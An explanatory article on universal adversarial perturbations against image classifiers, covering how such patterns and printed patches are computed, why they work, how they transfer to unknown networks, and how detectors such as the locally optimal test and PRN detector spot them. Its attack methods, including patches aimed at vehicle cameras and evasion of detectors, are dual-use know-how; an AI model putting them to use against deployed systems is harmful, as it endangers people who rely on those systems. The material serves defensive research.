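# Real-time detection of universal adversarial perturbations in deployed deep networks

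## What a universal perturbation is and what a detector has to decide

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single fixed pattern that makes a trained neural network give wrong answers on most inputs it is added to. Researchers have studied it mainly in image classification, where the pattern is usually a faint texture covering the whole picture. *Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, correctly labels a photograph as a great white shark. With such a texture added, the photograph still looks like a shark to a person, but ResNet50 labels it "brain coral". The same texture causes errors on thousands of other photographs.

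An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network errs on it. Most adversarial examples have to be computed separately for each input, which is awkward for anyone attacking a system while it runs. A universal perturbation is a pattern that is computed once, beforehand, and reused across inputs. A real-time detector tries to detect such a pattern in an incoming input before anything acts on the deployed network's output.

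### Definition

Let f be a classifier that assigns a label f(x) to each input x. A perturbation δ is universal if it satisfies two conditions:

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε  and  P[ f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) ] ≥ 1 − τ

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed. Papers measure the change by its largest effect on any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm) or by its overall Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm). A common ℓ∞ budget for universal perturbations is 10, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The probability is taken over inputs drawn from the data that the classifier meets, and τ is the share of those inputs on which the pattern may fail. *BackWeak* (2025) also requires x + δ to be a valid image, with every pixel inside the permitted range. There is no agreed value of τ at which a perturbation becomes universal; *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) says that it depends on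 context.

The fooling rate is the share of inputs on which δ causes an error when no detector is running. Researchers count these errors in two ways. The formula above counts changed labels, so an all-zero perturbation scores zero. Co and colleagues instead count outputs that differ from the true class. Their ResNet50 is right on 76.13% of clean images, so an all-zero perturbation would score about 24% on their count. The difference hardly matters at rates above 90%, but it can mislead when the attack is weak.

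An untargeted perturbation succeeds if it causes any wrong label. A targeted one has to produce a label t that the attacker chose, so that f(x + δ) = t for a large share of inputs, which is harder to achieve.

### How researchers compute one

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea and the name. Its procedure starts with δ = 0 and goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current δ already changes an image's label, the procedure moves on. If not, it uses an earlier algorithm, DeepFool, to compute the smallest extra change that would carry x + δ across the nearest decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible images at which the label switches. It adds this change to δ, shrinks the result to fit the budget if necessary, and takes the next image. It makes several passes and stops once the fooling rate on the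 set reaches the desired level.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their patterns from 10,000 images, about ten for each of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet collection, and tested them on 50,000 images not used to build them. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the fooling rate ranged from 77.8% on the network VGG-19 to 93.7% on VGG-F. With an ℓ2 budget of 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image, it ranged from 82.0% to 90.3% across the six networks. Random vectors of the same length changed the label of only 10% of images. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of unseen images.

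The perturbations also fooled networks they weren't computed for. One computed for VGG-19 had a fooling rate between 53.6% and 73.5% on the other five networks. The lowest rate in the comparison was 39.2%, for a perturbation computed for GoogLeNet and tested on VGG-16.

DeepFool made the procedure slow, and most later methods replace it with plain gradient steps. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) treats the search as an optimisation problem, which is to find the δ within the budget that maximises the network's average loss, the quantity that training normally reduces. Each step takes a small batch of images, computes which change to δ would raise the loss on that batch, moves δ in that direction and clips it back to the budget. The usual loss has no upper limit, so a single badly misclassified image could dominate the average while all the others stayed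 correct. The method therefore caps the loss of each image. It ran 13 times faster than the original. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, it reduced a network's accuracy from 95.2% to about 13%. For a targeted perturbation, the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen class instead of raising the loss for the right one.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, showed that the attacker does not need the network's training images. They computed targeted perturbations from COCO, a separate set of everyday photographs, and these were nearly as effective. All the fooling rates below are for ImageNet and an ℓ∞ budget of 10.

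| Network | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, training images | Zhang and colleagues, training images | Zhang and colleagues, COCO images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 88.9% | 76.8% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 95.0% | 91.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 90.1% | 79.9% |

The last column averages over patterns for eight target classes and counts any error as a success. Zhang and colleagues describe their measure as the share of misclassified images, so part of the gain over the original method may come from how successes are counted. Even so, the attacker doesn't need the defender's data, so keeping that data secret is weak protection.

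### Masks and patches

The perturbations described so far are masks, which are faint and spread over the whole image. The other main form is the patch, a visible pattern confined to a small region. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see. Their patch replaces the pixels it covers, so the change is not a fixed δ added to x, although the pattern stays the same from image to image. They trained it over many images with random positions, sizes and rotations so that it would still work once printed and photographed. In their demonstration, VGG16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker of the patch on the table, VGG16 classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

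Researchers describe a patch's size by the share of the image it covers, because a limit on the change per pixel isn't a useful measure for a patch. Co and colleagues found that patches covering 16% of the area caused at least 80% of ImageNet test images to be classified as the attacker's chosen class. Masks and patches pose different problems for a detector, because a mask alters every pixel by an amount that image noise could hide, while a patch is conspicuous but leaves most of the picture untouched.

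### Per-input perturbations and backdoors

A per-input perturbation is optimised for a single image and generally doesn't fool the network on others. Because it is fitted to that image, it can be much smaller than a universal perturbation. Shafahi and colleagues note that per-input perturbations with an ℓ∞ bound of 2 are often enough to degrade an ordinary ImageNet classifier considerably, whereas earlier work on universal perturbations used a bound of 10. A universal attack therefore requires a larger change to the image, which gives a detector a larger signal to find.

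Park and colleagues found that universal and per-input perturbations also differ in structure. They computed targeted perturbations of both kinds with the same gradient method on a ten-class version of ImageNet, so the two differed only in universality. When magnified, the universal patterns contained recognisable parts of the target class, such as birds' or dogs' heads, and small regions containing these parts produced most of the effect. The universal patterns also kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, whereas the effect of per-input perturbations fell to chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

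Backdoors are easier to confuse with universal perturbations, because in both cases one pattern works on many inputs. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training, typically by adding mislabeled examples that contain a trigger, and the trained network then responds to that trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes that a backdoor attacker can choose any trigger, whereas the form of a universal perturbation depends on the network and the attacker has to find it by analysis. Triggers also tend to succeed more often. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) distinguishes the two by when the attack happens, since a universal perturbation acts only when the network is in use, on a model that nobody has tampered with.

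Some researchers also describe natural backdoors, which are trigger-like features that a network has learned from unpoisoned data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) distinguishes these from universal perturbations partly by arguing that universal perturbations have no target label, but the targeted patterns described above do have one. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) instead links the term to accidental correlations in the training data. The distinction is not sharp, and a detector that monitors only incoming inputs may not be able to tell which kind of pattern it has found. The remedies still differ, because cleaning the training data can remove a planted backdoor, but a universal perturbation needs no contaminated data.

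### Why one pattern works on many inputs

A linear classifier shows the effect in its simplest form. Suppose that pictures have four pixels and that the classifier computes the score

s = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄

with output A if s is positive and B otherwise. The budget allows a change of 10 per pixel. The pattern δ = (−10, +10, −10, +10) lowers s by exactly 40, whatever the picture.

| Picture | s | s with δ added | Label |
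|---|---|---|---|
| (120, 100, 90, 80) | 30 | −10 | A becomes B |
| (60, 55, 200, 190) | 15 | −25 | A becomes B |
| (50, 70, 90, 95) | −25 | −65 | stays B |

One pattern flips both A pictures because the boundary between A and B faces the same way everywhere. It cannot flip the B picture, which needs the opposite pattern, −δ. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) point out that in any linear classifier with two equally common classes, a single vector can fool only half of the inputs. With more classes, it can fool a larger share, because a pattern that pushes one class's score above all the others changes the label of every input not already in that class. Something like this seems to happen in deep networks. In their 2016 experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw most images end up in a few "dominant" labels, which the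 researchers had not chosen.

Random noise is much weaker because changes of +10 or −10 with random signs mostly cancel. They typically move s by about 20 instead of 40. With d pixel values of equal weight, the aligned pattern moves the score by 10d and random noise moves it by about 10√d, so the aligned pattern is stronger by a factor of about √d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the factor is about 388.

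Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest step to a deep network's decision boundary for each of many images and found that a comparatively small set of directions accounted for most of these steps. Because deep networks are not linear, the boundary could in principle have faced a different way around every image. A random vector built from the 100 most important directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length in the full space.

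Their 2017 analysis showed mathematically that if the shortest steps across the boundary lie close to a space of m dimensions, moving one way or the other along a single direction changes the label of most inputs. The length needed grows as √m, compared with √d for random noise. For deep networks, however, m was too large for this result to explain perturbations as small as the ones they had found. The boundary's curvature helps explain them, because where the boundary bends around an image, a step in the direction of the bend crosses it sooner than it would cross a flat one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that if the boundary curves by at least κ along most directions of a shared m-dimensional space, a universal perturbation exists of length roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ, in units of an image's distance from the boundary.

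The experiment behind this is persuasive because it involves little searching. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the curved directions of a small network, LeNet, from only 100 CIFAR-10 images, then drew random vectors from the space of those directions. These vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images, about as many as the original algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 images. The evidence for larger networks is thinner and consists mostly of cross-sections of the boundary. As Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) acknowledge in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, many modern networks are also piecewise linear, so their boundaries strictly have zero or undefined curvature at every point. The argument therefore has to refer to the curvature of the boundary's overall shape.

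Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, which doesn't involve decision boundaries. To find out which part of a perturbed image determines the network's output, they feed the image, the added pattern and the sum of the two through the network separately, then correlate the resulting class scores. When the pattern is moderate random noise, the scores for the sum have a correlation of 0.91 with those for the image. When it is a targeted universal perturbation, that correlation drops to nearly zero, and the scores for the sum follow those for the pattern instead. They conclude that the universal perturbation is itself a feature, strong enough that the image acts as noise against it. Per-input perturbations, by contrast, produce scores on their own that have little to do with the final output.

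The success with COCO images fits this account, since background noise should be interchangeable. But Zhang and colleagues got worse patterns when they used Gaussian noise or blank white pictures as the background, so real images contribute something that these do not. The dominance was also weaker for untargeted patterns. Park and colleagues trained new networks on images whose labels matched only the perturbation added to them, then tested those networks on ordinary photographs. Networks trained on per-input perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy and those trained on universal ones reached 23.2%, compared with 10% for guessing. Universal patterns evidently draw on a narrow part of what a network uses to recognise a class.

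The two explanations are compatible. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), Jetley and colleagues showed that the directions networks rely on for accuracy are the same ones that make them vulnerable. A shared direction and a strong feature would then be two descriptions of the same thing. The explanations have different implications for detection, however. If the pattern is a dominant feature, it should leave an unusually strong and repeatable trace inside the network. The geometry implies that a list of known patterns would be a poor detector, because a whole space of directions yields universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained five for GoogLeNet just by shuffling the images, and these had almost nothing in common numerically (normalised inner products of at most 0.1).

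### Why an attacker on a live system wants universality

A camera on a moving car produces images that nobody could have known in advance, and each is soon replaced by another. To use a per-input perturbation, an attacker must first know the exact input, as Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*. The attacker must then run an optimisation and get the altered input to the network in time. A universal perturbation is computed offline, so the attack takes only one addition per image. A patch doesn't need even that addition, since the sticker stays where someone put it. Brown and colleagues remark that one person could make a patch and distribute it over the internet for others to print.

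The attacker may not know the network either. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an attacker who fixes a patch to roadside infrastructure without knowing which model a passing vehicle runs. The literature looks contradictory on how well universal perturbations work in that situation. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports the common observation that they transfer between networks better than per-input ones, but Park and colleagues measured the reverse. Most of the conflict probably comes from the goal of the attack, because Park and colleagues counted only outputs in the target class as successes. An attacker who does not know the network can expect to cause errors, but mostly not the specific errors he wants. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a pattern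 made on VGG-16 to produce the label "sea lion" left GoogLeNet wrong on 41.3% of images, but GoogLeNet's output was "sea lion" on only 0.02%.

Nearly all of these figures come from convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of small local filters. Many current systems instead use vision transformers, which divide the image into tiles and relate the tiles to one another. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, found that patch attacks developed for convolutional networks carry over to transformers, though how well depends heavily on how the transformer was pre-trained. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites recent studies in which universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks showed limitations on transformers. Transformers are still under threat, but the fooling rates from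 2016 do not describe how much.

### The detector's task

A defender can respond to universal perturbations in several ways, of which detection is the least demanding. Hardening changes the network so that the perturbation no longer works. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried training the network further on perturbed images, then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. The fooling rate on VGG-F fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, and repeating the process brought no further gain. Their later analysis attributes this to the many other directions still available for a perturbation. Shafahi and colleagues got much better results by alternately updating the perturbation and the network throughout training. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 91.8% accuracy under universal perturbation, compared with 9.2% for an ordinary network, but accuracy on clean images dropped from 95.2% to 93.5%. This protection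 holds for perturbations within the budget used in training, and it requires training the network anew.

Correction leaves the network unchanged and repairs the input. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes the main example, a "perturbation rectifying network" that processes each image before it reaches the classifier. Correction has to restore enough of the original image for the classifier to label it correctly, while a detector only has to decide whether the input has been perturbed. A detector can also run alongside a network that its operator cannot retrain. However, it leaves the operator without a label for the inputs it flags, so the system needs another way to handle them. Co and colleagues assume that the system discards them, but a vehicle would need a fallback.

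Nearly every detector works by computing a score for each input, high if the input looks perturbed, and flagging the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate (or true-positive rate) is the share of perturbed inputs that it flags, and the false-alarm rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Suppose a detector gives these scores to five clean and five perturbed images:

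- clean: 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 2.4
- perturbed: 1.0, 1.8, 2.9, 3.3, 4.0

At a threshold of 2.5, the detector catches three of the five perturbed images with no false alarms. At 1.5 it catches four and flags one clean image. To catch all five, the threshold must be below 1.0, and at 0.95 the detector also flags two of the five clean images. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen perturbed input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Here the perturbed image scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.88, compared with 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

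Papers often report the AUC because it does not depend on a threshold, but a deployed detector needs one. Co and colleagues choose a tolerable false-alarm rate and set the threshold at the score that only that fraction of trusted clean images exceeds. Where nearly all inputs are clean, the tolerable rate must be very low, so only the far left of the ROC curve matters, and two detectors with the same AUC can differ widely there.

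Co and colleagues count a detection whenever their detector flags an input that carries the pattern, even if the network classified it correctly, because they want to notice failed attacks as well as successful ones. The remaining harm is measured by the undetected success rate, which is the share of all perturbed inputs that the network misclassifies and the detector misses. Papers often call this the attack success rate, but others use that name for the fooling rate without a detector. Co and colleagues define it as the "proportion of non-flagged perturbed inputs that have been misclassified", which could mean a share of all perturbed inputs or only of those not flagged. If a detector flags 900 of 1,000 perturbed images and the network misclassifies 80 of the other 100, the rate is 8% under the first reading and 80% under the second.

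## Finding the perturbation in the image itself

The most direct way to detect a universal perturbation is to look for it in the pixels. In the simplest case, the defender already has the exact pattern, perhaps from an earlier attack, and only has to decide whether an image contains it. Defenders can rarely count on having the pattern, but this case has an exact solution that detectors for less familiar patterns can build on.

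### Testing for a known pattern

Let h be the known pattern and x the incoming image, both as lists of pixel values, and let p₀ be the probability density of clean images. If someone made x by adding h to a clean image, that clean image was x − h. So x has density p₀(x) if it is clean and p₀(x − h) if it is perturbed. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test that flags x when the ratio p₀(x − h)/p₀(x) exceeds a threshold detects at least as many perturbed images as any other test with the same false-alarm rate.

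Suppose that each pixel of a clean image varies independently around its mean, following a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With μ for the list of means, the logarithm of the ratio is

ln [ p₀(x − h) / p₀(x) ] = [ hᵀ(x − μ) − ½‖h‖² ] / s²

Since ½‖h‖² is the same for every image, the detector only needs to compute hᵀ(x − μ). It subtracts the mean μ from the image, multiplies each pixel by the corresponding value of h and adds up the products, which amounts to correlating the image with the pattern h. This score averages zero over clean images and ‖h‖² over perturbed ones. Its standard deviation is s‖h‖ in both groups, so their means are ‖h‖/s standard deviations apart.

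As a hypothetical example, a pattern of +10s and −10s on 225 pixels has a length of 150. If s is 50, the separation is 3 standard deviations. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above the clean average, and the detector catches about 91% of perturbed images. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold rises to 3.09, just above the perturbed average, and the detector catches only about 46%. The AUC is 0.98 in both cases.

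By the same formula, a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels would give a separation of about 45, and detection would be almost perfect. Real detectors do worse because photographs do not follow this model and the defender rarely knows the exact pattern.

The easiest assumption to fix is that pixels are independent. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and a covariance matrix Σ describes how strongly they vary together. The best score then becomes hᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), with a separation of √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h). Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a standard deviation of 50, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Adding 10 to both gives a separation of only 0.21, because they often rise together in clean images. Adding 10 to one and subtracting 10 from the other gives 0.89, because sharp contrasts between neighbours are rare. Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to changes that are rare in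 clean images, so a fine-grained pattern is easier to detect than a smooth one of the same size.

### The locally optimal test

In *Locally Optimal Detection of Stochastic Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Goel and Moulin (2020) extended this test to a defender who knows neither the exact pattern nor the attacker's target class. They assume that the attacker picks a target class t, draws a pattern h at random from a distribution for that class, and adds λh to the image, where λ is the strength of the attack.

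For a weak perturbation, the density changes almost linearly:

p₀(x − λh) ≈ p₀(x) − λhᵀ∇p₀(x)

Averaging over all the patterns that the attacker might draw replaces h with their mean, h̄ₜ. Dividing by p₀(x) and taking the logarithm then gives the log-likelihood ratio for class t, which is −λh̄ₜᵀ∇ln p₀(x) plus an error that shrinks with λ². The strength λ only scales the score, so the detector doesn't need to know it. Because the target is also unknown, Goel and Moulin compute the score for every class and keep the largest:

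T(x) = maxₜ [ −h̄ₜᵀ ∇ln p₀(x) ]

The gradient ∇ln p₀(x) has one component per pixel and points in the direction in which the image would most quickly become more typical of clean images. If an attacker has pushed an image along h̄ₜ, the gradient tends to point along −h̄ₜ, which makes the inner product of the gradient and −h̄ₜ large and positive. The detector flags the image if the largest such product exceeds the threshold.

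For a single target class, the test is "locally optimal", meaning it approaches the best possible test as λ approaches zero. Taking the maximum over classes is a common convention with no such guarantee. It also raises the false-alarm rate, because each additional class gives a clean image another chance to cross the threshold. If the scores for different classes were independent, holding the false-alarm rate at 5% would reduce the 91% detection in the example above to about 68% with 10 classes and about 23% with 1,000. Scores for real classes are not independent, so the actual loss should be smaller.

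The remaining difficulty is p₀, since nobody knows the true density of photographs. Goel and Moulin replace it with a simple model. They convert the image to greyscale, cut it into tiles of 8 by 8 pixels and treat the tiles as independent draws from one Gaussian distribution. For a tile xᵢ, the gradient is then −Σ⁻¹(xᵢ − μ), and the score becomes

T(x) = maxₜ Σᵢ (h̄ₜ)ᵢᵀ Σ⁻¹ (xᵢ − μ)

where the Σᵢ in front means a sum over the tiles and (h̄ₜ)ᵢ is the part of the mean pattern that falls on tile i. This is the correlation test for a known pattern, applied once per class with the mean pattern in place of the exact one. The tiles make it practical. A covariance matrix for a whole greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels would have about 1.26 billion distinct entries, whereas the matrix for one tile has 2,080, and each image supplies 784 tiles from which to estimate them. In exchange, the model ignores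 colour and any relation between pixels in different tiles.

Training has two stages. In the first, Goel and Moulin estimate μ and Σ from image tiles and compute h̄ₜ as the average of sample perturbations for each class. In the second, they adjust these values and the threshold to separate clean from perturbed images in a labelled set where half the images are perturbed. (Their formula for this stage has an extra minus sign, apparently by mistake.) μ and Σ may no longer describe clean images accurately after this stage, because it changes them to improve the detector's decisions. The detector is then closer to a small trained classifier whose form comes from statistics.

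The second stage may also compensate for a crude model. Goel and Moulin's 2018 poster, *Random Ensemble of Locally Optimum Detectors for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tested an earlier version on a linear classifier that distinguished aeroplanes from cars. Mixtures of several Gaussians detected weak perturbations much more often than a single Gaussian did. The poster traces the approach to digital watermarking, in which an owner adds a faint signal to a picture so that a detector can find it later. Goel and Moulin treat the attacker's pattern as a watermark.

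The journal version, *Fast Locally Optimal Detection of Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), adds an approximate lower bound on the detection probability that is close to the measured values. It also reports that the detector runs at least 100 times faster than the main competing detector. These results assume an attacker who ignores the detector. Goel (2022), in *Locally optimal detection and randomization defenses against universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that an attacker who accounts for the detector can compute perturbations that evade it.

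### The Perturbation Rectifying Network

That competing detector learns the traces of a perturbation from examples instead of using a statistical model of images. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, built it as part of a system that detects and corrects perturbed images. The system processes each image in five steps.

1. A small convolutional network, the Perturbation Rectifying Network (PRN), takes the image and produces a corrected version.
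2. The system subtracts the corrected version from the original, which leaves a difference image.
3. It converts the difference to greyscale and applies the discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves ranging from broad gradients to fine texture. It keeps the logarithm of each wave's absolute strength.
4. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of examples by as wide a margin as possible, uses these strengths to label the image as clean or perturbed.
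5. If the label is "perturbed", the protected network classifies the corrected image. Otherwise it classifies the original.

The content of a photograph is much stronger than the perturbation. Subtraction should cancel most of that content, so the support vector machine receives mainly what the rectifier removed. Because it receives absolute strengths, a difference image and its negative produce the same input, whereas the correlation test gives them opposite scores.

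Akhtar and colleagues train the rectifier in front of the protected network, whose parameters they leave unchanged. They adjust the rectifier until the two together give each image, clean or perturbed, the label that the protected network alone gives to the clean version. The rectifier therefore learns to restore labels and doesn't have to reproduce the original pixels. Correcting clean images reduced the network's accuracy by 1 to 2% in some cases, so the system needs a detector to decide when to use the correction.

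Training requires many different perturbations, and the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues was too slow to produce more than about 100, so Akhtar and colleagues made synthetic ones by combining real ones. Starting from zero, their procedure repeatedly picks a real perturbation at random, scales it by a small positive factor and adds it to the total. It stops when the largest pixel change reaches the budget and keeps the result if its Euclidean length is at least the average for the real ones. The synthetic perturbations fooled the network somewhat less often than the real ones but made training faster and the rectifier better. They add limited variety because each is a weighted sum of real ones. In two examples in the paper, the normalised inner products with the closest real perturbation are 0.71 and 0.83.

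For each of three networks, Akhtar and colleagues computed 50 perturbations with a fooling rate of at least 80%, 25 with an ℓ∞ norm of 10 and 25 with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000. They kept 5 of each type for testing and expanded the other 20 to 250 with synthetic ones. The test set consisted of 10,000 new images, each with a 50% chance of receiving one of the 5 test perturbations. The table gives the detector's accuracy, which is the share of all test images that it correctly labels as clean or perturbed. Akhtar and colleagues call this the "detection rate".

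| Network | Tested on ℓ2, trained on ℓ2 | Tested on ℓ2, trained on ℓ∞ | Tested on ℓ∞, trained on ℓ∞ | Tested on ℓ∞, trained on ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 94.6% | 92.4% | 98.5% | 81.3% |
| CaffeNet | 98.1% | 84.2% | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| VGG-F | 92.5% | 92.5% | 98.6% | 98.1% |

When the training and test perturbations had the same type of norm, the detector's accuracy was between 92.5% and 98.6%. Akhtar and colleagues kept the normalised inner product of any two perturbations of the same type to at most 0.15, so this is good evidence that the detector generalises within a type. It evidently learned something these patterns have in common beyond their pixel values.

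Changing the norm had little effect in four of the six comparisons but reduced accuracy sharply in the other two. On GoogLeNet, accuracy on ℓ∞ perturbations fell from 98.5% to 81.3% when the detector was trained on ℓ2 perturbations instead. With equal numbers of clean and perturbed images and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a detector with 81.3% accuracy would miss about a third of the perturbed images.

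Akhtar and colleagues point out that GoogLeNet's ℓ∞ perturbations were harder to detect because they were shorter, with an average Euclidean length of about 2,400, compared with 2,850 for the other two networks. The shape of the patterns must have mattered as well as their size, because the detector had no trouble with ℓ∞ perturbations when its training included them, and the ℓ2 perturbations it had trained on were shorter still.

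### A comparison on the same images

*Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) describes a third detector, by Agarwal and colleagues (2018), that is simpler than the other two. It flattens each image into a row of pixel values, then uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which a collection of images varies most. Each image is reduced to a shorter list of numbers giving its position along those directions, and a support vector machine separates clean from perturbed images. The detector worked well on three face databases, with two perturbation algorithms and four networks.

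Agarwal et al. and Akhtar et al. had tested only untargeted perturbations. Goel and Moulin point out that these push most images into a few dominant labels. To see whether the detectors could handle the greater variety of targeted perturbations, they trained all three on them and measured accuracy on sets in which half the images were perturbed. For ImageNet, the perturbations had an ℓ∞ norm of at most 10.

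| Detector (accuracy on ImageNet) | Protecting ResNet18 | Protecting GoogLeNet | Protecting AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally optimal test | 0.981 | 0.968 | 0.953 |
| PRN detector | 0.979 | 0.963 | 0.940 |
| PCA detector | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The PCA detector did no better than chance on ImageNet, where Goel and Moulin kept 5,000 components, which accounted for more than 95% of the variation between images. The discarded components may have held the most useful evidence, since a faint pattern stands out best in the directions where clean images vary least. But that cannot be the whole reason, because on CIFAR-10 they kept all 1,024 components and accuracy still reached only 0.60 to 0.68. A linear support vector machine separates perturbed images from clean ones along a single direction, and there may be no single direction that suits patterns for many different targets. The locally optimal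 test avoids this problem by using a separate correlation for each class. Faces are also much more alike than ImageNet photographs, which may explain the earlier success.

The other two detectors performed almost equally well. The locally optimal test was slightly better on all three ImageNet networks, but the PRN detector was better by 0.001 or 0.002 on three of the six networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The largest gap was 0.02, in favour of the locally optimal test. These results independently confirm the PRN design, since a different group retrained the detector on another kind of perturbation. They also suggest that a deep rectifier is unnecessary for this task, because greyscale tiles and a Gaussian model achieve about the same accuracy.

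Goel and Moulin also varied the strength of the perturbations while holding the false-alarm rate at 5%. Both detectors maintained high detection rates over a wide range, and on ImageNet the locally optimal test's detection rate declined less as the perturbations became weaker. Its undetected success rate, the share of all perturbed inputs that fool the network and escape detection, was lower than or equal to that of the PRN detector. Attackers face a trade-off because weak patterns escape detection but rarely fool the network, while strong ones often fool it but are detected.

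Accuracy and the detection rate at 5% false alarms are not enough to judge whether a detector is suitable for a system in which attacks are rare. If the scores followed the normal distributions of the known-pattern example, accuracies of 0.953 and 0.981 would correspond to separations of about 3.3 and 4.2 standard deviations. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector would then catch about 60% and 86% of perturbed images. The real scores may have heavier tails, in which case it would catch fewer.

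### Perturbations unlike the training samples

All three detectors rely on samples that resemble the attacker's pattern. The locally optimal test uses them to compute h̄ₜ, and the other two train on perturbed images. A defender who has the protected network can generate samples with published algorithms, but the attacker may have used another algorithm, norm or network.

The formula for the locally optimal test shows how much this could matter. Suppose the possible patterns for a class are m vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. Their mean then points only slightly towards each of them, and in the simple model with independent pixels, the separation is √m times smaller than for a known pattern, or about 7 times smaller with 50 patterns. Targeted patterns probably overlap much more than these vectors do, because those aimed at the same class contain similar features, as Park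 and colleagues found. Goel and Moulin used 50 perturbations per class for CIFAR-10, 10 for CIFAR-100 and only 2 for ImageNet. They describe setting aside images for testing but not perturbations, so their accuracies may largely measure how well the detectors recognise perturbations they were trained on.

Akhtar and colleagues tested their defence on perturbations held out from training, and they also tried training and testing on perturbations made for different networks. They report the protected network's accuracy under the complete defence as a percentage of its accuracy on clean images. For ℓ∞ perturbations, this figure was between 92.2% and 96.4% when the training and test perturbations came from the same network. It dropped to about 74% when the training perturbations came from GoogLeNet and the test perturbations from CaffeNet or VGG-F. It stayed near 90% in both directions between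 CaffeNet and VGG-F, which have similar architectures. A defender who generates training perturbations from the wrong network may therefore lose much of the protection, although these figures combine failures of detection with failures of correction.

Newer detectors are trained on imitation adversarial noise to avoid collecting attack samples. *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (2023) trained a detector on real faces and artificially altered copies of them, without any adversarial examples. This approach assumes that different attacks produce similar enough noise for an imitation to represent all of them.

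Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended this idea beyond faces in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*. They first apply a common attack, the fast gradient sign method, to 1,000 images and estimate the mean and covariance of the resulting noise. This attack shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction increases the network's loss. For each batch of training images, they randomly shift the mean and covariance and draw new noise from a Gaussian distribution with those values. They then restrict the noise to visually prominent areas with strong edges, add it to half of the images and train an ordinary image classifier to tell the two halves apart.

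Wang and colleagues justify the method with a theorem stating that the noise distributions of all attacks within a given budget lie close to one another, so enough random shifts will cover them all. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the proof assumes only that the noise is small. It applies equally to harmless noise of the same size, and it does not show that the distributions are close enough for a detector to generalise. The Gaussian assumption is also rough, because the fast gradient sign method changes each pixel by one of only two values, apart from clipping. The case for the method therefore depends on its test results.

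Those results are good for per-input attacks. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4, Wang and colleagues report AUCs between 0.986 and 0.993 for five gradient-based attacks not used in training, and between 0.922 and 0.988 for five attacks that use generative models. The choice of starting attack made little difference on CIFAR-10, where each of six alternatives gave AUCs above 0.99.

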